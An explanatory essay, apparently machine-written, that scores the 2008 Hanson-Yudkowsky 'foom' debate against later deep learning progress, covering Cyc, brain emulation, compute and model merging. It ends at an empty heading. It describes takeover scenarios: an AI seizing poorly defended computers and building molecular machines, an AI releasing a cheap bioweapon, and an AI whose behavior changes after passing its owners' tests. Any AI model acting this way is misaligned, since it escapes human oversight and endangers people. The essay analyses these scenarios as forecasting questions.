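# Hanson or Yudkowsky: whose AI predictions fit the deep learning era better?

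## What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about, 2008 to 2013

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of artificial intelligence (AI), mostly in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. They mainly argued about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, but they also made predictions about how AI would develop. People still disagree about whose record is better, and they keep assessing the debate because events can confirm or refute these secondary predictions long before the main question is settled. Yudkowsky's record also matters because many people who worry about AI defer to him. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* described the weaknesses in his record because newcomers to the AI risk community tended not to know about them.

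The main record is *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), or the Foom book, which runs to more than 700 pages. Hanson was then an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. He had some training in physics and had worked for nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the book's publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which he had co-founded as the Singularity Institute. The book collects the 2008 blog posts, guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, a transcript of a live debate in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, later pieces by both men, and a summary by Kaj Sotala. The audience at the live debate favored Yudkowsky's side by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson's by 33 to 32 afterwards.

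Yudkowsky expected that at some point in its development AI would "foom", his word for "a fast, local increase in capability." By fast he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. The AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He noted that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local".

Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps in the world economy's growth rate and thought that after the next jump, the economy might double every week to month. But he doubted that a single machine would produce that growth. He estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and believed Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10%.

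### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky argued that a mind's architecture, its general design, matters much more than what it has learned. His favorite evidence was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, and their brains have almost the same areas as ours. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and its prefrontal cortex about six times. That modest difference produced a technological civilization in which chimpanzees play no part. He said at Jane Street that chimpanzees even know things we don't, such as how to fish ants out of an anthill with a branch, but that they don't do better than us in any field of science.

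Yudkowsky came to argue more strongly from the gap between human and chimpanzee intelligence. In 2008 he called the gap only weak evidence that intelligence has a threshold, because the two lineages had been separate long enough for a good deal of complex adaptation. In 2011 he argued that five million years was too short for any major change in brain architecture.

Yudkowsky thought that if small changes in design did so much for humans, a few deep insights might do the same for AI. By an insight he meant knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. At Jane Street he guessed that AI needed about ten more: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand. Probably not a hundred either." He based this partly on the size of the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, and only some thirty thousand genes for the whole body. He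 thought a brain that grows from so little information couldn't depend on thousands of separate principles. He admitted that his number was closer to intuition than to measurement.

Yudkowsky illustrated compounding with two ways of holding a bond. If the bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line, y = m·t, where t is time and m is the yearly payment. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, growth is proportional to the amount already accumulated, so dy/dt = m·y (m is now the rate of return), which gives the exponential curve y = e^(mt). Human scientists improve their tools and knowledge, but their brains stay the same. An AI that rewrote the program it thinks with would become better at making the next rewrite.

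Yudkowsky didn't believe that anyone could forecast a real AI from equations for self-improvement, but he concluded from them that a self-improvement loop should either die out or explode. Steady growth at a pace humans could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely. In a pile of uranium, the reaction fades if each neutron releases an average of 0.9994 further neutrons, and runs away if the average is 1.0006. Eurisko, a program written in the early 1980s by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, improved some of its own rules of thumb and then stopped making progress.

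Yudkowsky needed a further argument that the growth would be local, and he based it on the state of the field in 2008, when AI projects had incompatible designs and borrowed little from each other. An improvement to one program would be hard to sell to other projects and impossible to apply to human brains, so the gains, and the further gains built on them, would stay inside the project that made them.

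### Hanson's case

The closest precedent Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's work. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help his team make better tools. In 1968 he showed an audience in San Francisco the first computer mouse they had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. He was right about the technology unusually early, but his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved it. He wrote that effective tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of makers and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting because a mouse doesn't change its user's brain.

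Hanson thought minds were like tools in this respect, and he called what minds accumulate "content", which included facts, skills, routines, strategies and a sense of which patterns deserve attention. This view was why he admired Cyc, the project Lenat turned to after Eurisko. Cyc's staff enter common-sense knowledge by hand as statements in a logical language (for example, that Bob works as an engineer), and a reasoning program draws conclusions from them. Lenat had decided that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and Hanson thought anyone who admired Eurisko should take its maker's conclusion seriously.

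He also compared a mind to New York, whose value lies in thousands of details rather than any one thing. If a planner laid out a better street grid in the desert and invited the world to move there, few people would go.

Hanson accepted the facts about chimpanzees but interpreted them differently from Yudkowsky. He argued that language let humans pass on discoveries precisely, so each generation started with more than the last, while chimpanzees couldn't copy enough to keep up. On this account, humans outpaced chimpanzees by accumulating content, after some initial change made that possible. He granted that the initial change might have been architectural, and asked how many more like it remained to be found. The chimpanzee comparison can't answer that question, because it is a single case and is as consistent with one lucky threshold as with a long series of them.

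Hanson based his argument for shared growth on economic history, in which he counted three great accelerations: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Early humans displaced their rivals almost entirely. Farming spread about half by farmers taking land and half by their neighbors copying them. Industry gave Edinburgh and northern Europe an advantage, but they needed a large economy around them, and others could imitate what they did. The gains spread more evenly each time. Hanson expected machine intelligence to continue this trend, because an owner who kept a design secret would miss out on improvements from other users.

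Hanson and Yudkowsky read history differently because they disagreed about method. Hanson used "abstraction" to mean a way of grouping things by some features and ignoring the rest. New abstractions are easy to invent, so he wanted people to test them on familiar cases first: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." For AI, he preferred the concepts of growth economics, which many researchers had tried out on real economies, to the theory of "optimization" that Yudkowsky had largely developed himself. Even so, Hanson thought there was a 25% to 50% chance that his own series of growth spurts would not continue as before.

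Yudkowsky replied that past data usually fit several abstractions equally well, so a good fit doesn't show which one to apply to the future. He also asked how well the rule would have worked for the arrival of human intelligence, if an observer could use only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that such an observer might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This limits the rule, but gives no reason to trust an untested theory instead.

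### A brain in a box in a basement

The two views differ most clearly over a scenario that Yudkowsky called, borrowing a phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement." A small team adds a few deep insights of its own to what others have published and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. The AI starts out ignorant, but this barely slows it down because it absorbs human knowledge from the internet at machine speed. It may also seize poorly defended computers or rent more. As it improves, it works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made ones from a laboratory that delivers within 72 hours, and uses them to start building molecular machines, by which point it leads the world.

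Yudkowsky thought the main thing that could stop an intelligence explosion was each self-improvement yielding too little to enable the next. At Jane Street he named conditions under which the scenario "does go out the window": that no architecture can beat the brain's, that nothing can run faster, and that there is no quicker way to produce content than the one civilization used.

Hanson argued that an AI built in a basement would have competitors whose machines had the same fast chips and editable code. When one team found an improvement, the others would adopt it, so all the machines would improve together. To pull ahead, the AI would need an insight that let it find further insights faster than all the sharing teams combined, even though it started out knowing almost nothing. He thought that possible but very unlikely. He expected a project to get ahead in one line of work, as firms do,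 and still depend on everyone else for the rest. He also saw physical obstacles, since an AI would find it hard to build equipment unnoticed if manufacturing stayed in large central plants. And if a foom took two years and people noticed it after one, they would have a year to destroy the machine. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

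Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson kept switching between claiming that no great leap in ability was available and claiming that many groups would make the leap together. The complaint has some force. Hanson granted that a box the size of a brain could be vastly more powerful than a brain, so his case depends on there being no shortcut past the slow accumulation of improvements.

### Neural networks and the line between architecture and content

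Neither man based his case on neural networks, which have since come to dominate AI. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers train the network instead of writing its rules. They repeatedly run it on examples, measure its errors and adjust the weights to reduce them. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which reach the same performance with less compute. A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text, most of it written by people. In self-play, a system learns a game by playing against copies of itself.

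Yudkowsky recalled telling a questioner that his work was "emphatically not" using neural networks. He objected that people liked them for solving problems in ways nobody understood, and he wanted to understand intelligence before building it. Hanson expected machine intelligence to come first through brain emulation. Engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working copy on a computer. The copy, which he called an "em", would inherit the brain's content.

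In a neural network, the layout and training method are most naturally called architecture, and the trained weights content. But Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on the boundary between the two. Hanson said at Jane Street that he would call most of what is in a head content, and that Yudkowsky might call it architecture. Anyone scoring the debate has to decide where the boundary lies first, because a simple design that learns nearly everything from human writing can seem to support either man.

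### Loose predictions and uncertain dates

Both men were very unsure when machine intelligence would arrive. They agreed that it would more likely than not come within a century, and that progress so far did not strongly suggest it would come in the next few decades. Hanson guessed that brain emulation would take two to six decades. 1a3orn's *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) quotes Yudkowsky as saying, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either."

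Hanson and Yudkowsky did not offer their remarks about Cyc, sharing or hardware as forecasts to be scored. 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer who later scored them, calls them "incidental" predictions and found it painful to extract clear ones from such a long text. Yudkowsky said that his theory supported only loose, qualitative conclusions. Hanson set a stricter standard in 2008, when the two discussed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's record. He said that scoring forecasts properly calls for a probability for each item and someone else's forecast of the same things. The Foom book often includes competing forecasts but rarely gives probabilities.

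## First claims of victory, from AlphaGo Zero to ChatGPT, 2017 to early 2023

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, and Yudkowsky took it as evidence for his side of the debate. The first AlphaGo had started by studying games between human experts, and it used one neural network to suggest good moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero had a single network and learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Before each move, it searched ahead through likely continuations. The search found better moves than the network did alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict what the search would choose, which made later searches better too. The program was superhuman after three days and went on to become the strongest version of AlphaGo yet. It played matches on only four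 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, but needed far more hardware for training.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that Hanson had relied on the need for accumulated human knowledge as the barrier to rapid gains in many fields at once. DeepMind had discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and got a better player. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson had also expected AI companies to depend on components from many other firms, which would keep any one laboratory from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than such a system would be. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build it, the reason was either Google's chips or DeepMind's skill at using published ideas.

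The speed of progress also impressed Yudkowsky. Within about two years, and without any program rewriting itself, Go programs went from having no real chance against a professional to playing so far above human level that their makers were losing interest. He wrote that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains.

Yudkowsky expected Hanson to answer that Go is a special case, because a program can produce all the experience it needs by playing itself. But humans had the same rules to work from and took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. If Hanson wanted to argue that facts about the wider world are much harder to learn, Yudkowsky wanted that assumption written down so that people could watch for evidence against it.

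The same month, Hanson replied that the debate was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He said computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. In his view, these tools hadn't brought human-level AI close because engineers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and managing those combinations is most of the work. He had never meant that people had found every simple tool, so one more did little to change his view. He thought the human brain was the best evidence of how complex a broadly capable system must be.

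When readers insisted that the result had to be evidence of something, Hanson compared it to a large terrorist attack. An attack is some evidence that attacks are getting worse, but each earlier day without one was evidence of the opposite, and the whole period may show no change.

AlphaGo Zero refutes the idea that an AI needs human knowledge to become very good at something hard. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do in an economy. Both Go players see the whole board, the legal moves are limited, and a computer can work out the consequences of each move exactly, whereas a company deciding what to sell has no such simulator. DeepMind's lead in Go was also short, since Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a program of comparable strength, in 2018. But Hanson's reply is hard to test, because he could describe almost any success as one more tool.

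A reader who leaned toward Hanson suggested that either a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform or long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would favor Yudkowsky. Hanson agreed that this was the most relevant kind of evidence.

The second finding resembles what happened over the next few years, if "complex" refers to the program that people write. Developers made language models far more capable mainly by enlarging them and training them on more data, while keeping much the same basic design. But the number of weights grew enormously, and if their contents count as complexity, then complexity and capability rose together. Nobody in the 2017 exchange settled which meaning they intended, so the test's result depends on the old question of where architecture ends and content begins.

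### GPT-3 and the line from Hanson to Yudkowsky

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave Yudkowsky a better case than a Go program did, because it could do many things that nobody had specifically trained it to do. When it wrote a working app from a short description, he claimed "a substantial victory of my model" over Hanson's and asked whether Hanson disputed that the result favored his model.

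In September 2021 Yudkowsky went further. He said that on a spectrum running from Hanson's position to his own, events had landed well past his own, on the side away from Hanson's. He was unpleasantly surprised by how simple a system could be and still begin to generalize, and by how fast such systems improved with more compute. Later that year he wrote that, judging by how history had gone, he "came off better than Robin Hanson" in the debate.

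GPT-3 fits one part of Yudkowsky's view well, because a single general design handled tasks for which Hanson would have expected many specialized parts. But in 2008 Yudkowsky had based his case for rapid progress on deep insights and self-improvement, whereas OpenAI built GPT-3 by making a known kind of network much bigger.

Yudkowsky admitted this in a transcribed 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He said he had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his most powerful answer to Hanson's objections, and had missed that those objections could fail earlier, in a more boring way, if developers used thousands of chips and got results. He still believed that self-improvement would carry an already capable AI much further, so in his view he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that such an argument becomes incorrect if it assumes that nothing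 else will come along and make it less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed. Ngo also thought that anyone who had known in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming should have put less confidence in self-improvement as the key to the subject.

The surprise moved Yudkowsky toward Hanson in one respect. If AI could become very capable without improving itself, he said, it was more plausible that the world would spend some time with interesting but not superintelligent systems before any foom began. That change is hard to place on his single line, which combines the simplicity of AI systems, the speed of progress and the role of self-improvement. Another problem is that people remember the debate differently from how it was written. 1a3orn, who reread the Foom book for *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, found that their recollections differed somewhat from the positions the two men had set out.

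### The argument over forecasting records

By the spring of 2022 Yudkowsky was comparing himself with forecasters too. That May, DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could handle both text and games. Users of Metaculus, a website that scores people's probability forecasts once the outcomes are known, then moved their estimated date for a weak form of general AI several years closer. Yudkowsky wrote that being slightly better at weighing evidence means a lifetime of "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions."

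Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, objected that Yudkowsky had published no probabilities of his own, so nobody could compare him with the people he was criticizing. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had implicitly predicted another shift in the Metaculus forecast. After it moved by about five years, he had asked in April what it would look like in three more years. Within a month it moved about as far again.

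A commenter called artifex replied that most Metaculus users would have predicted a swing of that size at some point in three years. Later figures support this, as the site's estimate rose from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September and later fell to 2038.

The comments soon turned to the debate with Hanson. Zack M. Davis, who writes on LessWrong, offered one of Hanson's predictions that could help settle who had done better. Hanson had written that AIs able to read and use Cyc should be feasible "well before" AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Davis thought language models had pretty clearly falsified this, since they learned from ordinary writing and never needed Cyc. He suggested that they also counted against Hanson's remark that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

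But Davis warned against treating this as a forecasting record. When neither man has specifically predicted an event, a supporter can still explain afterwards why his side was less surprised, which Davis thought was not much harder than rationalizing the view in the first place. The warning also applies to 1a3orn's later surprise test, though a clear statement such as Hanson's about Cyc is harder to explain away than a general outlook.

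Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, gave the most detailed comparison in the comments on Jotto999's post. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how much to expect from AI. He also thought Yudkowsky looked unusually good for expecting general methods to beat separate engineering for each field, while Hanson looked typical of the time.

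Christiano was harsher about Hanson's timeline of about 300 years. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come toward human level in 20 years, and then extrapolated. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, had said 5%, which implies 400 years in total. Christiano tried ten of the letter puzzles used in her field on OpenAI's model at the time, and it got nine right. The one it missed asked what "z" becomes if "a" becomes "ab". The model answered "z b", and Christiano presumed the right answer was "z y".

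He favored Hanson on what he saw as the debate's main subject, whether a small group could suddenly take over the world. AI projects now cost billions of dollars, and the important results increasingly came from the largest ones. To him, the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looked, if anything, crazier than it had in 2008. People were now asking whether a $10 trillion company might grow explosively to $300 trillion, the figure he used for a company as big as the world, and he considered that a completely different question. Still, he thought Yudkowsky's view looked better than Hanson's across all their 2008 disagreements.

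Christiano and Yudkowsky made one bet that anyone can check, on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores.

### How small can a leading team be?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Christiano had dismissed small teams too soon. As he remembered it, OpenAI had about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at the release of GPT-3. He guessed that nine well-chosen people from the 30 could have made 80% as much progress, because a few researchers contribute far more than the rest.

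Christiano agreed that the GPT-2 team was tiny, with well under ten people. But GPT-2 was nowhere near taking over the world, and teams were growing as the systems improved. Most of the work was now engineering. Many laboratories had methods of roughly equal quality and differed mostly in how much they were willing to spend. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a small team would win by finding a far more efficient way to build AI, which Christiano thought looked increasingly unlikely.

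Habryka answered that in 2016 a skeptic could have pointed to 500-person laboratories in the same way, and then a team of about ten had launched the leading project. He accepted that scale had mattered most in the last few years, but expected this to change as AI began to speed up programming. Christiano thought a team that worked three times faster with an AI coding tool fit Hanson's story better than Yudkowsky's. The companies making such tools were selling them to everyone instead of keeping them.

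They also disagreed about what a takeover would involve. Habryka said that an AI might kill most of humanity with a biological weapon that cost about $5,000 to develop, without first becoming rich, so the size of the largest companies was irrelevant. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky had described something more specific, an AI so much better at research than everyone else that it could soon build more than the rest of the world combined. Christiano's description of Yudkowsky's position in the Foom book was correct. Habryka's scenario may be a serious danger, but it wouldn't show that Yudkowsky was right about growth if it came true.

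In March 2023, ten months into the exchange, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a list of contributors. Davis counted 290 names after removing duplicates, but noted that some of these people worked on products or legal matters. Habryka called this "definitely counterevidence" to his view, which he had already become less confident in over the previous year. He still expected many small groups to stay less than 12 months behind the leaders, and thought it was just becoming plausible that a small team with good AI tools could overtake the large companies.

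Leading projects have since become much larger, at least in hardware. By 2026 the largest AI data centers drew hundreds of megawatts. A small team can still have the best idea, but to use it on that scale the team needs a great deal of money and probably someone else's machines, whose owners will want a share of the proceeds. This is much closer to the economy Hanson described than to a small team working alone in a basement.

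### Compute, data and a third way to score the debate

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made the fullest case yet that Hanson had been more accurate. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* included the Foom debate among its examples of Yudkowsky's overconfidence. When Hanson pressed him in that debate on the size of the jump he expected, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with advanced nanotechnology might plausibly multiply economic output by 10^20 in little more than a week. Garfinkel thought such an extreme claim needed very strong support. The support he found was mainly the small size of the genome, the apparent simplicity of the brain, the comparison with chimpanzees, and the fact that natural selection, a simple process, had produced human minds.

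Garfinkel thought the AI of 2008 had misled Yudkowsky. At that time, programmers improved a system mostly by writing better code, so it was natural to imagine an AI improving itself the same way on a modest computer. Since then, progress had required huge amounts of compute and data. Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of underrating both, and 1a3orn later sided with Hanson on this point. Garfinkel didn't claim that Hanson had foreseen deep learning, the training of large neural networks with many layers. In the comments, he added that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and too keen on systems with many separate modules.

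Habryka disliked the post. He thought Yudkowsky's expectation of sudden, local progress with relatively little compute was still roughly correct, and he would have judged Hanson more harshly, although he gave both men a lot of credit for seeing early that AI would matter. He first cited Christiano as another critic of Hanson's predictions, then corrected himself because Christiano thought Hanson had done better than Yudkowsky on sudden jumps and on competition between projects. Another commenter was amazed that anyone could think a decade of deep learning had strongly vindicated Hanson.

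Habryka also complained that the examples were one-sided, and Garfinkel himself had described them as cherry-picked. That makes the post a poor guide to how often Yudkowsky is right, but it doesn't affect whether AI turned out to need a lot of compute. Jotto999, who had insisted that informal predictions don't amount to a track record, faced a related complaint after sharing Garfinkel's post. A critic asked why such evidence should count against Yudkowsky but never for him. Jotto999 answered that if someone without a scored record claims to have anticipated events well, others may fairly list what he seems to have got wrong.

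One LessWrong commenter had taken AlphaGo as a sign that Yudkowsky was right. Another thought it was misleading of Yudkowsky to use a single line running from Hanson's views to his own, because deep learning lay mostly off to one side of that line and contradicted each man in a different way. The second commenter's view fits the evidence better, because whether one general design can replace many specialized ones is a separate question from whether a leading AI is cheap to build. GPT-3 was both general and expensive.

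The same discussion also covered Yudkowsky's idea that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a chimpanzee and the idiot. If so, an AI should take a long time to reach the bottom of the human range and then pass through it very quickly. One commenter said that programs had usually moved through the human range fairly smoothly, even when this took only a few years. Christiano, in his comments on Jotto999's post, also thought the prediction was doing badly across many fields. The evidence supports neither a sudden leap past human experts nor the centuries of slow progress that Hanson had forecast.

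### Hanson's position before and after ChatGPT

Hanson kept his view despite the new systems. In September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was too early to put much effort into the risks of AI, because people would know more later and the resources had other uses in the meantime. Hanson (2022) began *Foom update* from the same thought, arguing that people have usually waited for concrete examples before working out how to control a new kind of machine or institution, and that someone in the year 1000 could have done little useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts.

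OpenAI's ChatGPT alarmed many people after its release in late 2022, and in March 2023 Hanson restated his case at length. He still expected another great jump in economic growth within the next few centuries, most likely because of AI, perhaps in the form of brain emulations. He thought the change would take about a decade, which would leave plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal AI systems that didn't do what their owners wanted.

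He called foom logically possible but said it required many things to go wrong together. It would take a powerful innovation that no rival could copy, which he had already thought unlikely in the original debate. The AI would also need to be good at almost everything important, including managing its own enormous internal organization, and to have its own plans and goals. Finally, its behavior would have to change drastically after it passed its owners' tests, without anyone noticing in time.

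Hanson thought chatbots were an odd reason for new alarm because they weren't agents with hidden intentions and didn't improve themselves. This was a fair description of ChatGPT at the time, but it is much less reassuring about later systems that carry out long tasks and help with AI research. A few days later, he added that even if text prediction reached human performance with enough data and hardware, that wouldn't be sufficient for foom. The system would also have to be very good at designing and testing alternatives to its own architecture, and even then foom wouldn't be guaranteed.

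Later that year Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, argued that foom needs several things that are each rare: very large single advances, technologies that improve a wide range of abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. Language models are a good candidate for the second, since one model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. No single project kept them secret, and by 2022 Christiano could already point to many laboratories with roughly equal methods.

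## The June 2023 scorecard: Cyc, brain emulation and whether AI advances are shared

By 2023 some people were saying that Hanson had won the debate and others that Yudkowsky had, often from memory. That June, 1a3orn checked what each man had written in the Foom book. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* covers only this text because a critic who draws on everything a person has said can easily pick out the best or worst of it. Using the debate also means that each man's forecasts can be judged against the other's.

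1a3orn scored only predictions for which strong evidence had emerged in the 15 or so years since they were made, and mostly ones that Hanson or Yudkowsky had repeated. 1a3orn skimmed the passages on the origin of life and the morality of taking over the world, and thought overlooking a major statement was a more likely mistake than badly misjudging one.

1a3orn compared the two men by asking whose view would have left a believer more surprised by what happened. This test works on claims without dates or probabilities, and it can count against a forecaster even if his claim might still come true. Its drawback is that the scorer has to imagine what a believer would have expected.

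| Claim, worded so that Yudkowsky agrees and Hanson disagrees | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach to machine intelligence | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before brain emulation | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs won't easily exchange learned content | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project won't help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than compute | Hanson |
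| Human content matters little compared with the right architecture | Open |
| Simple architectures will generalize very well | Open, since Yudkowsky probably never claimed it |
| Progress will come from a few big insights, not many small ones | Open, leaning to Hanson |

1a3orn concluded that "Hanson probably does a little better" overall, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson. Giving Cyc a great deal of weight might produce a tie, though 1a3orn thought compute should count for somewhat more than Cyc.

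Hanson's three-to-two lead counts two claims about sharing separately. As 1a3orn noted, they are nearly the same claim, and counting them once ties the score at two to two. Any lead for Hanson then depends on compute, which the next section covers.

1a3orn also credited Hanson's method. Hanson had predicted from economics alone that AI systems would become more alike and that advances in one would help its competitors. Yudkowsky had based his expectations about compute on human evolution and skull size, and they mostly failed.

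In LessWrong's yearly review of older posts, one reviewer used this post to question the whole exercise of scoring old predictions. The reviewer argued that forecasters predict the future and write it down, whereas astrologers write things that later readers will take for correct predictions. If people still seriously dispute how a prediction turned out, "it might have been astrology the whole time." This objection barely applies to Cyc, because Hanson named a project and described what serious AI builders would do with it. It applies more to the claims about sharing, where readers who agreed on most of the facts disagreed about whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was right.

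One commenter wanted to postpone most verdicts and judge only two groups of questions. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky had the obvious advantage on short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson had it on compute, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

### Cyc and brain emulation

By 2023 the company behind Cyc counted 25 million axioms in its knowledge base. Hanson had called the collection's size and scope "truly spectacular". He expected serious AI projects to import its contents, even if they used another design, but the leading language models did not need Cyc's axioms.

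Yudkowsky had proposed testing such programs by replacing every English name inside them with a random string and seeing what they could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, would play exactly as well as before. Cyc might still count, or check a simple set of axioms for contradictions, but he thought it would contain no knowledge of the real world, because a word like "engineer" had meant something only to the person who typed it in.

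Language models pass a version of this test. Software turns each piece of text into an arbitrary number before the model sees it, so the model starts with scrambled names and learns from how they occur together. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, but text turned out to be a much richer source of knowledge than he suggested when he dismissed it.

Hanson conceded in 2011 that Cyc might not have enough content yet, or might have the wrong content or format. 1a3orn pointed out that Cyc still had customers, who could audit its reasoning as nobody can audit a neural network's. He added that a believer could consistently say Cyc would eventually succeed. One commenter did say so, calling hand-written methods the only path to general AI and language models a toy that couldn't reason. That position is much harder to defend now that language models do a good part of a leading laboratory's research.

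Hanson thought brain emulation was slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to arrive first, while Yudkowsky expected AI first. In 2023, 1a3orn judged that AI was well on its way and emulation was as distant as it had been in 2008, but counted this only slightly in Yudkowsky's favor because both men had been so unsure of their predicted dates.

A slight preference for emulation counts only a little against Hanson. If he had given emulation a 55% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky had given it 20%, to use invented numbers, AI's arrival would favor Yudkowsky by 80 to 45, which is less than two to one. Hanson was also comparing emulation with AI that people write by hand, and neither man was describing a network that learns nearly everything in training.

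### Can AIs share what they have learned?

Whether AI advances are shared is closer to the main dispute, because AIs that trade what they learn would tend to improve together, as Hanson expected.

Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that a chess programmer could get a database of games, but that nobody sold knowledge in a form that a new program could use directly. He thought sharing would be hard even between AIs of the same design, because two AIs that each saw an apple for the first time would form their own concepts of it and build further ideas on those concepts, until their thoughts were "written in a different language." He expected the problem to get worse before it got better as AIs grew more sophisticated, and doubted that they would overcome it before a foom.

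He allowed some exceptions in an essay reprinted in the Foom book. Programmers might build a family of closely related AIs to trade with one another, and superintelligences could probably translate. He added that cheaper computing makes it easier to pass on the raw data and let each AI do its own learning.

Hanson thought the variety of designs in 2008 was a sign of a young field. New technologies start out in many styles and then settle on one that later looks obvious, and he gave steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail as examples of styles that lost. He wrote that commercial developers try much harder than visionaries to match standards.

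1a3orn called Hanson "the clear winner" here. AI had converged on neural networks, and largely on one kind, the transformer, a 2017 design in which each part of a text draws on the other parts most relevant to it. People, rather than the AIs themselves, were moving content between AIs, and commenters under the post discussed several ways of doing this.

Weight averaging combines two networks with the same layout by replacing each pair of matching weights, a and b, with (a + b)/2. People had merged image generators this way after training each further on different pictures, and the merged model handled both kinds.

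Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Hobbyists trained versions of LLaMA, Meta's downloadable model, on examples written by GPT-4, which they could do without access to GPT-4's weights.

Developers can also join a vision model to a language model. The vision model turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a connecting part, trained on pictures with text, converts that list into a form the language model can use. DeepMind's Flamingo joined two existing models and set records on several benchmarks. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* then got good results with a linear map as the connection, which multiplies the list by a single table of numbers. This is the best evidence against Yudkowsky's apple argument, because the two networks had learned separately, from different kinds of data, and a very simple translation worked between them.

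Several readers of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought 1a3orn had favored the wrong person on this question. One said that two language models couldn't improve each other by exchanging anything internal, and that laboratories basically always train a new large model from scratch after changing the design. Another was surprised by how much developers throw away, and thought Yudkowsky's view fit this far better than Hanson's.

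A commenter, apparently cfoster0, replied that research had shown averaging also worked on image classifiers and language models. In one version, researchers subtract a network's original weights from its weights after further training, and the difference captures what it learned. Adding several of these differences to the original network can give it several skills. But all these methods require the networks to share a starting point and their early training. The order of units inside a network is arbitrary, so two networks that start separately may store the same feature in different places, and averaging them mixes unrelated features. The first critic called this requirement a "pretty huge obstacle" that ruled out most pairs of large language models.

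Another commenter looked forward to more transfer between language models over the next two to three years. The commenter thought there had been little so far because most models were trained on nearly the same text and so had little new to transfer. They also thought it should be possible to train one model on computer code and another on ordinary text, then combine them.

Developers have since transferred abilities between AI models. Google's *LLM Augmented LLMs* (2024) connected a general language model to a smaller one trained on code, without changing either model's weights, and got better results on programming tasks. The same year, the Japanese company Sakana AI merged a Japanese language model with English models trained for mathematics, all built from the same base model, and the result could solve math problems in Japanese. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released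 small models from Alibaba and Meta that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its own reasoning model R1. This training made them much better at mathematics.

Yudkowsky was therefore closer to right about the internals of these systems than 1a3orn acknowledged. Separately trained language models can't simply swap weights, and his remark about cheap computing fits laboratories that train new models from scratch. But competitors don't need to understand a model's internal representations if they can train their own models on its output. Hanson clearly wins on whether designs converge, and wins more narrowly on whether systems share content.

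### What counts as "source code"

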